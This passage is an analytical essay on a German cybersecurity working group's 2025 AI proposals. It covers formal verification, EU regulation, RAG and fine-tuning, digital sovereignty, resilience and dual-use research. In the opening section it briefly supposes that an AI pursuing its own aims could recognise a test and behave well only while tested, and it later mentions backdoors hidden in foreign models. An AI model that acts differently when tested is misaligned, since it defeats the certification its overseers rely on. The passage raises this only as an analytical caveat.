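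The most ambitious element is formal verification, which proves that a property holds for all inputs of a certain kind instead of testing them one at a time. Take a network with a single unit, which outputs 2x − 6 if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and sounds an alarm if the output is above 4. For every x between 6 and 8, the output is at least 6, so the alarm always sounds. Testing individual values could not establish this, because there are infinitely many of them. For a malware detector, the proof would show that no change to a particular malicious file, within stated limits, can make the detector classify it as harmless.

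Larger networks contain many such units, and each can be on or off. For any one pattern, the network reduces to a linear formula that a program can check. But ten units allow 1,024 patterns, and 50 allow more than a quadrillion. Marabou, a tool the working group names, rules out many patterns without checking them one by one. Its predecessor, Reluplex, became known in 2017 for verifying properties of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, which had 300 units each. Language models have billions of parameters. The working group concedes that scaling these methods, automating them and fitting them into the routines of companies and authorities is a major challenge.

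Size is one difficulty. Another is that a proof needs an exact statement to prove, and nobody can define bad medical advice mathematically. With language models, proofs seem more promising for the conventional software around the model. If the hospital has proved that its access control never lets a patient file leave the building, the assistant cannot send one out, whatever instructions the letter contains. The working group's wording allows for this, since it includes verified basic components and verified procedures for adapting a system.

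Together these are supposed to form a "chain of trust". The term is also used for the secure start-up of computers, where a chip checks the first program before running it, that program checks the next one, and so on. The paper does not describe the equivalent for AI. Presumably a verified base system would load only models with a valid certificate, which would cover the training data and every later change.

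In this paper, control of AI means that a system works reliably and that outsiders cannot manipulate it. Eckert and her co-authors do not discuss AI systems that pursue their own aims, nor does she in her February 2026 interview with Akademie Aktuell. Strict access control would also limit a system with its own aims. But the certificates would be less useful, because a system that recognised a test could behave well during it, and more frequent testing would not help.

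### Three EU laws

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models. According to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, the Act has been taking effect in stages since 2024, and its chapter on general-purpose models has applied since the summer of 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

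The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital components, from baby monitors to operating systems. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited weaknesses since 11 September 2026, and the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

The NIS 2 directive obliges companies and authorities in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents. EU countries had until 17 October 2024 to turn it into national law. Germany's law came into force in December 2025, more than a year late. BSI's *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung des Innenausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages*, dated 10 October 2025, comments on the German bill.

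Germany was also late with the AI Act, missing the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the responsible authorities. Science Media Center attributes this to the early end of the previous government. Parliament held a hearing on the German bill on 23 March 2026. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026) includes among its experts the heads of the BSI, the data protection authority and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks. Eckert seems not to have testified to parliament on any of the three laws.

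### Eckert on regulation

Eckert has said little about regulation under her own name. In the Akademie Aktuell interview, she asked politicians to remove regulatory hurdles to innovation. She also called the rules for operators of critical infrastructure a start and said that much more investment in resilience was needed. She named no law, though the second remark may well refer to NIS 2. She therefore can't be described simply as a supporter or an opponent of regulation.

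In the June 2025 paper, the working group accepts the AI Act as given and wants developers to build its requirements into new systems from the beginning. On bureaucracy in general, it writes that many procedures make sense but cause a lot of manual work. It proposes keeping the requirements and making compliance easier to show. This is also the most natural way to reconcile Eckert's two remarks in the interview.

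One of its proposals concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can develop and try out AI systems under an authority's supervision before putting them on the market. Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one, alone or jointly with others. When the working group wrote its paper, the deadline was 2 August 2026 and the government planned to give the task to the Federal Network Agency. Eckert and her co-authors suggested using the sandboxes to try out the new test methods and secure platforms for running AI. They also wanted the state to publish worked examples quickly, so that small firms would know what the law requires of them. Places in a sandbox are limited and most small firms will never get one, so the published examples may matter more than the sandboxes.

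The other proposal is to automate compliance checks. Generative AI would continuously test whether an organisation complies with data protection law, NIS 2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, and document the results. The working group suggests combining this with two machine-readable formats. OSCAL, from the American standards institute NIST, describes security measures and how to assess them, and CSAF is for warnings about weaknesses. If a warning arrives about a flaw in a hospital's database software, the system could check whether the hospital uses the affected version, record the date of the update and file the evidence for the next audit.

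Much of this needs no generative AI, since an ordinary program can compare version numbers and will not report an update that never happened. Language models are more useful where someone has to interpret text or code. Fraunhofer AISEC reports a study with Google and TUM in which language models looked for places where software processes personal data. The models were accurate enough to support human reviewers. An auditor should also know which entries in the file come from measurements and which come from a model's interpretation of a document.

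Automated checks also need criteria to test against. According to a Fraunhofer IPA text published by the research news service idw in March 2026, the AI Act still lacked harmonised standards, the agreed technical rules by which companies can show that they comply. As a result, an outside body must assess more AI systems. This supports the working group's call for criteria and test methods, and means more work for testing laboratories. German criteria could help in the meantime, but a company that sells across Europe will want a standard that authorities in every member state accept.

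## Digital sovereignty, resilience and defence research

A certificate can show that an AI model is reliable, but users still depend on whoever built the model. In its June 2025 paper, the Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat proposed a way to reduce this dependence without building a German rival to ChatGPT.

### The case for specialised models

Training a large general-purpose model takes enormous amounts of computing power and electricity, and the working group wrote that the result is often overtaken within a few months by newer models, including some that are open and free. Eckert and her co-authors thought Germany and Europe could build large language models, and they named several, including those of Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. But they considered such models "eher ungeeignet" (rather unsuitable) for bringing German companies lasting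 benefits.

Unlike OpenAI, German companies and authorities have data from their own factories, infrastructure and offices, and people who know what the data mean. The working group therefore wanted them to develop smaller, controllable models for particular tasks, trained on their own carefully checked data. It called this a complementary path, so it was not asking the state to stop funding European language models. It also wrote that experts agreed specialised models were valuable, but it cited none of them.

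Eckert has made the same case on her own. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI & WIR*, she told a conference in Berlin in September 2025 that Germany should "invest primarily in domain-specific AI". She said that trustworthy and resource-efficient AI for important industries would also substantially improve the country's digital sovereignty.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval

The proposal relies on two techniques for adapting an existing model. For example, the Bundesanstalt für Post und Telekommunikation, a federal agency that handles benefits for staff of the former state postal service, receives about 27,000 cases a month, many of them on paper, according to Behörden Spiegel's *Intelligente Prozesse und konkrete Use Cases* (2026). Suppose it wants a language model to sort the letters and draft replies.

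It could use fine-tuning for the sorting. Staff would collect 5,000 old letters, note which department dealt with each one, and continue training an open-weight model on these pairs. This training adjusts the model's parameters until it usually names the right department. Because the model can already process German, this costs a tiny fraction as much as the original training.

LoRA, a common shortcut, further reduces the resources needed by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. If one layer of the model is a 4,096 × 4,096 table, it has almost 17 million entries. The addition can be the product of a 4,096 × 8 table and an 8 × 4,096 table, which together have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many.

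Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) suits the replies better. The agency first splits its rules and guidance into short passages. A program turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a widow asks which documents she needs for a survivor's pension, the program turns her question into a list too and looks for the passages with the most similar lists.

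Real systems use hundreds of numbers for each passage, but two are enough to show the idea. The question might become (0.8, 0.6), a passage on survivors' pensions (0.6, 0.8) and one on changes of address (0.96, −0.28). Multiplying the question's numbers by the corresponding numbers for each passage and adding the results gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the pension passage and 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.60 for the other. The pension passage scores higher, so the program puts it into the model's input along with the question, and the model drafts a reply from it.

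If the rules change in January, the agency replaces one document and does not need to retrain the model. The clerk can check the draft against the passage, and staff can delete a confidential file from the database, whereas removing it from a model that has learned from it is very hard. The working group valued RAG for this traceability and control. RAG adds the passages to the model's input and leaves its parameters unchanged, though the working group wrote, less precisely, that it feeds checked data into the training process.

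The working group acknowledged that RAG does not prevent hallucination. The search may find the wrong passage, or the model may misread the right one. The database also has to be well organised, and often it isn't. Menhard (2026) wrote in *Digitalministerium will KI-Agenten für die Verwaltung* that German authorities store their knowledge in documents instead of machine-readable data, and criticised the digital ministry for promoting AI agents without first fixing this. A language model can search documents, but if a folder contains three versions of the same guideline, somebody still has to decide which one applies. This is the expensive part of "curated data", and the working group did not estimate its cost.

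### Recommendations 1, 4 and 5

In Recommendation 1, Eckert and her co-authors ask the state to fund basic research. They want new model designs and training methods that use less energy and can run on computers in different places, which today's methods can do only under very limited conditions. They also want researchers to work out why language models behave as they do, since most current work explains a model's answers afterwards and ignores the training that produced them. They hope a better theory would make it possible to suppress hallucination and improve reasoning. They see a particular opportunity for Europe in agents made up of several smaller AI systems that work together.

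Under Recommendation 4, which is more practical, the state should quickly enable German companies and authorities to safely use the powerful language models that others have already brought to market. To do this, researchers and companies should develop trustworthy environments on existing cloud infrastructure, where users can run the models and train them further under their own control.

Recommendation 5 is a pilot project in public administration to produce a blueprint that other authorities and companies could copy. It would run on standard cloud infrastructure and could combine open models with an authority's own checked knowledge. Officials would keep control over who sees which data and could trace whether an answer was correct. The working group thought a first version using public data could be ready within a few weeks. The BSI and the data protection authorities would be closely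 involved in the project.

The pilot was also supposed to work with KIPITZ, the federal administration's AI portal. ITZBund, the government's IT service provider, runs the portal, and authorities can already connect their own databases to it through RAG. heise online's *Invisible Revolution* puts the planned 2026 budget at €1.7 million and the estimated hardware costs at €40 million. In 2025 each authority still had a separate version of the portal. The working group wanted the blueprint to allow controlled sharing between authorities.

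In October 2025 the digital ministry invited bids for a project much larger than a pilot, a "sovereign" cloud platform for AI applications to be supplied by two contractors (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, *BMDS-KI-Plattform*, 2025). It awarded the contracts, worth about €250 million, on 21 May 2026. Neither winning consortium includes one of the big American cloud companies (Chizhik, *Germany Stack*, 2026). Deutsche Telekom and SAP came first. STACKIT, the cloud provider of the German retail group Schwarz, supplies the infrastructure for the other winning group (STACKIT, *A milestone for digital sovereignty*).

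Langkamp reports in *Telekom to Build Sovereign AI Platform for the German Federal Government* that KIPITZ will be one of the first applications on the new platform. The platform should also let federal, state and local authorities share infrastructure, much as the working group had hoped. But Langkamp's announcement does not mention the working group, and the ministry would probably have wanted such a platform anyway. Eckert and her co-authors wanted to start small, learn from the results and make ordinary clouds trustworthy through technical safeguards, whereas the ministry placed a large order and relied partly on the choice of supplier.

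It is too early to say whether the platform will end the duplication that bothered the working group. In December 2025, ÖFIT's *Vorstudie* (2025) observed that more and more parts of the administration were developing their own generative AI systems, and warned that too many parallel developments would waste resources. The platform belongs to the Deutschland-Stack, a planned set of common technical standards and services for all levels of government. In July, the federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof (2026), urged the ministry to push ahead with overall planning for the stack and get the main standards adopted quickly.

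### How sovereign is an adapted foreign model?

Recommendation 4 is about sovereignty over fine-tuning, operating and adapting language models, but not building the underlying model. This is the working group's answer to the objection that a system using a foreign model on a foreign cloud is not very sovereign. An authority should control its data, its additions to the model and the environment in which the model runs, and it can then buy the rest.

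That answer works better for some risks than for others. Suppose the postal agency runs an adapted American model on an American company's servers in Frankfurt. Confidential computing can stop the cloud company from reading the letters, provided the agency trusts the maker of the chips. But the company could still switch the servers off, for its own reasons or because its government orders it to. The agency would then have to move to another provider, which is feasible if it has copies of the model and the database and has practised the move. Even full control over the servers would not reveal a backdoor planted in the original model.

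Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues (2025), in *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung*, examined how the federal administration's own language-model projects work. Most ran open models from outside Europe on the administration's own hardware, and staff could replace a model with low to moderate effort. The researchers, from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS, saw little danger of blackmail and noted that the systems only assisted staff, so a failure would not stop an authority from working. This is good evidence that the administration can use foreign models and keep a fair amount of sovereignty. But the data are from early 2025, and the study deliberately left out cloud infrastructure. Its findings will also become less reassuring as authorities give AI more important work.

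The June 2025 paper is unreliable on what developers have released, which an authority needs to know to judge its dependence. It defines an open-source model as one whose code, training data, design and parameters are all public. It then gives Mistral 7B as an example of a truly open model, although Mistral released the parameters under a free licence but not the training data. It calls DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, open source, but says a few lines later that nobody knows what data went into it. It classes Google's Gemma as closed, although anyone can download its parameters and heise online lists it with Meta's Llama and DeepSeek among the main open models for authorities.

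The mistakes matter because recommendation 5 is to use "open source" models. If Mistral 7B counts as one, an authority could follow the recommendation and still be unable to inspect the training data.

### The premises in late 2026

General models do become outdated as fast as the working group said, but the leading companies have changed much less, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep replacing their own models. In its summary, the working group called the early providers' lead fleeting. In its recommendations, it said more cautiously that this lead required further heavy investment. The more cautious statement has proved right, because the companies made that investment.

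The other premise, that open models catch up, is half true. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed models. A six-month-old model is adequate for sorting letters but may be useless for finding software flaws before an attacker does. An authority that wants the best open model also has to accept a Chinese one, and the working group advised caution about DeepSeek because of its unknown training data and Chinese censorship. The group reported that Australia and Italy had already banned DeepSeek from government offices, but it thought the model's efficient design could be a blueprint for European models with checked data and no censorship.

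Specialised models also age. The postal agency's sorting model inherits the abilities of the model it started from, so when a much better one comes out, the agency will want to repeat the fine-tuning. It can reuse its collection of checked letters and rules with the next model. This strengthens the case for investing in data, but weakens the idea that small models are a way to avoid the race to build large ones, because someone still has to build the large model they start from. At present that is usually a company in the United States or China.

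The main argument for European models of comparable strength follows from this. *Wettbewerbsfähige KI-Modelle für die deutsche Wirtschaft*, a 2025 brief from Eckert's own research organisation, Fraunhofer, argues that Germany can achieve sovereignty only across the whole chain, from data and models to training methods and computing infrastructure. It calls for Germany to develop its own base models and then refine them for administration, industry and transport. It also warns that without products of its own, the country would probably lose important skills. People who have only adapted foreign models, for example, may not know how to train one.

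Fraunhofer agrees with Eckert about specialisation but disagrees about where to start. It does not explicitly call for a model that beats the American ones. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist at RWTH Aachen University, is more ambitious and has campaigned for years for a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded European centre with enough computing power to keep up with the largest companies. Wachsmann and colleagues are more tentative and recommend that the government evaluate, and possibly pursue, its own open European language model.

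The strongest reason to go that far is security. Access to the best American models depends on the companies and their government, and Mistral's models solved none of the tasks in Thorsten Holz's exploit benchmark in May 2026. A European model as good as the best American ones would give defenders access that nobody could take away. But Europe would have to pay for it again every few months, and that cost put the working group off. A public model that was always a year behind would have the disadvantages of both approaches.

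At its digital summit in November 2026, the German government presented a plan to make Germany an "AI nation" by 2030, the first joint roadmap of its AI task force, according to Menzel (2026), in *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag*. *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), by the digital rights organisation Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, says the plan combines four strands: secure access to the world's best models, European models as a fallback, specialised industrial models, and research on new kinds of AI and chips. Eckert's paper also calls for using powerful models already on the market, for specialised models and for research on new kinds of AI, but it recommends neither European fallback models nor chip research. The Zentrum criticised the plan's lack of money and feared that the European strands would disguise continued dependence on American companies. Some experts would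 prefer Germany to stay out of the AI race, as Bergt (2026) reported from the summit for the newspaper taz in *Digitalgipfel*.

### The Hightech Agenda

AI is one of six key technologies in the Hightech Agenda, the federal government's programme for research and innovation. The government wants at least ten percent of economic output to be generated using AI by 2030, and it wants at least one AI "gigafactory", a very large computing centre, in Germany. When Eckert chaired a discussion of the agenda with the research minister, members of the steering committee asked for clear, measurable targets, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme. The ten percent target is unclear because an economist could count all of a car factory's output as soon as it uses AI for quality control, or only the part that AI adds.

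In *Innovation policy*, a signed article in the magazine of the engineering association VDE, Eckert (2026) welcomed the agenda. The research ministry has set aside €18 billion for 2025 to 2029, including €5.5 billion from special funds and €4.5 billion from the Climate and Transformation Fund. She saw the funding as a sign of clear political will, but wrote that "politics does not create innovation". In her view, the state should provide computing capacity, easier access to data and room to experiment, and use public money to attract private investment. Companies with their own research already pay for more than two thirds of German research and development.

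She also sees gaps. The article calls for more attention to less visible fields, such as materials science and the engineering of complex autonomous systems. Fusion reactors and quantum computers need materials that must first be developed. In her February 2026 interview with Akademie Aktuell, she said that the agenda should look beyond the car industry to industrial production more broadly. She also said that the government should close the gaps no later than the programme's next update.

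Eckert speaks most directly about dependence on chips. She said a shortage can bring whole industries to a halt and that Germany needs new approaches to become more sovereign. In a Bitkom survey cited by Wachsmann and colleagues, 49% of German companies called themselves strongly dependent on imported semiconductors and another 34% somewhat dependent. For AI, the figures were 20% and 47%. Even a model that a German company has trained itself and runs in a German data centre needs specialised chips. American companies design the leading ones, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them. Eckert's proposals for AI don't address this dependence, which is one reason why she treats microelectronics as a separate priority.

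Her sharpest criticism is of the slow pace of funding. She told Akademie Aktuell that a typical programme pays for three years of research and ends at technology readiness level 4. Level 4 on this nine-step scale means that a technology works in the laboratory, and level 9 that it works in real use. She wants programmes to start and evaluate faster, to stop sooner when something fails, and to involve companies from the beginning. She also wants fewer regulatory hurdles and more freedom for researchers to leave for a start-up and return, which can damage an academic career in Germany.

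Stopping early makes sense for software, where a few months of trials show whether anyone wants it. But fusion power takes decades, as Eckert points out, and a programme that cancelled every project without quick results would have cancelled fusion long ago. In the VDE article she replies, in effect, that such research produces marketable intermediate results, which is plausible for lasers and quantum sensors. Her claim that intensive research into key technologies "always pays off" in the long term is too strong, since nobody can know in advance which technologies will be key.

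### Resilience

Eckert told Akademie Aktuell that Germany was not sufficiently prepared for attacks on critical infrastructure. Energy, transport and health services have to be open and connected to work, so operators cannot seal them off completely. Any system that people can use, she said, is also open to attack. She therefore wants operators to plan for successful attacks, so that they can keep basic functions going, isolate the affected parts without paralysing the rest, and shut down and restart systems in an orderly way.

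Eckert said resilience requires spare capacity, such as alternative energy sources, backup communication networks and duplicate IT systems for hospitals. If one municipal utility fails, others should be able to step in. IT specialists have long thought this way, she said, but for critical infrastructure this approach often fails because of the cost.

If a hospital's computer system is down 1% of the time, the hospital loses about three and a half days a year. With a second system that fails independently, both are down together only 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. But if both systems run the same software, an attacker can use one flaw to bring down both, and the second system hardly helps. Resilience requires a backup that is different from the original, or one that works on paper, and this costs more than buying the same system twice.

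Eckert gave no figures for her verdict on critical infrastructure, but the BSI's later finding that resilience was improving only slowly supports it. Her emphasis on resilience also fits her modest idea of AI sovereignty, because an authority that can work without its AI system for a week has time to replace the supplier and doesn't have to accept its terms.

### Dual use and civil clauses

Eckert links resilience directly to defence because an enemy would attack the same power grids and hospitals. She told Akademie Aktuell that she considers the term "dual use" outdated because, in computer science and many other fields, almost every technology has both civilian and military uses from the start. A knife can cut cucumbers or serve as a weapon, she said, depending on the intention and the context.

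Her alternative is "Dual Use by Design", in which developers ask at the beginning whether their work might have military uses and design it accordingly. A drone might need a sturdier power supply, for example, and a satellite stricter approval, because nobody can physically access it later. In her view, researchers should also consider how others could misuse their work. Some projects need secrecy, which she acknowledged conflicts with the openness of science.

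She wants dedicated centres where people choose to work on technology that also matters for defence. She does not expect every researcher to do this, and wants freedom of research to remain intact elsewhere. Her example is the new innovation centre on a former air base in Erding, near Munich, where TUM, the German Aerospace Center and others work with the armed forces in a protected setting. Bavaria is funding a defence laboratory on the same site.

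Many German universities have instead adopted civil clauses, which commit them to research for civilian or peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen, where Eckert was once a professor, has had one since 1986. The education union GEW defends these clauses because it believes universities should serve peace and stay out of military research. Bavaria banned them at its state universities in 2024, so TUM cannot adopt one. Eckert does not mention the clauses in the interview.

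Eckert's knife comparison is a good argument against a clause that lists forbidden technologies, because the list would have to include encryption, image recognition and most of computer science. It is a weaker argument against a clause about purpose. If intention and context make the difference, a university can ask who is paying for a project and what they want it for, and turn down a contract from the armed forces while admitting that its other research could be useful to them. The union's position is therefore compatible with Eckert's description of technology. Eckert and the union disagree on the political question of whether a university should help to defend the country.

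Separate centres are a reasonable compromise because they let people who object to military research keep their distance. They work only if joining is really voluntary, which becomes doubtful if defence money grows while other research budgets shrink. Secrecy is a problem for those who join, because a young researcher in Erding may not be allowed to publish. Eckert complains in the same interview that only publications count for an academic career in Germany.
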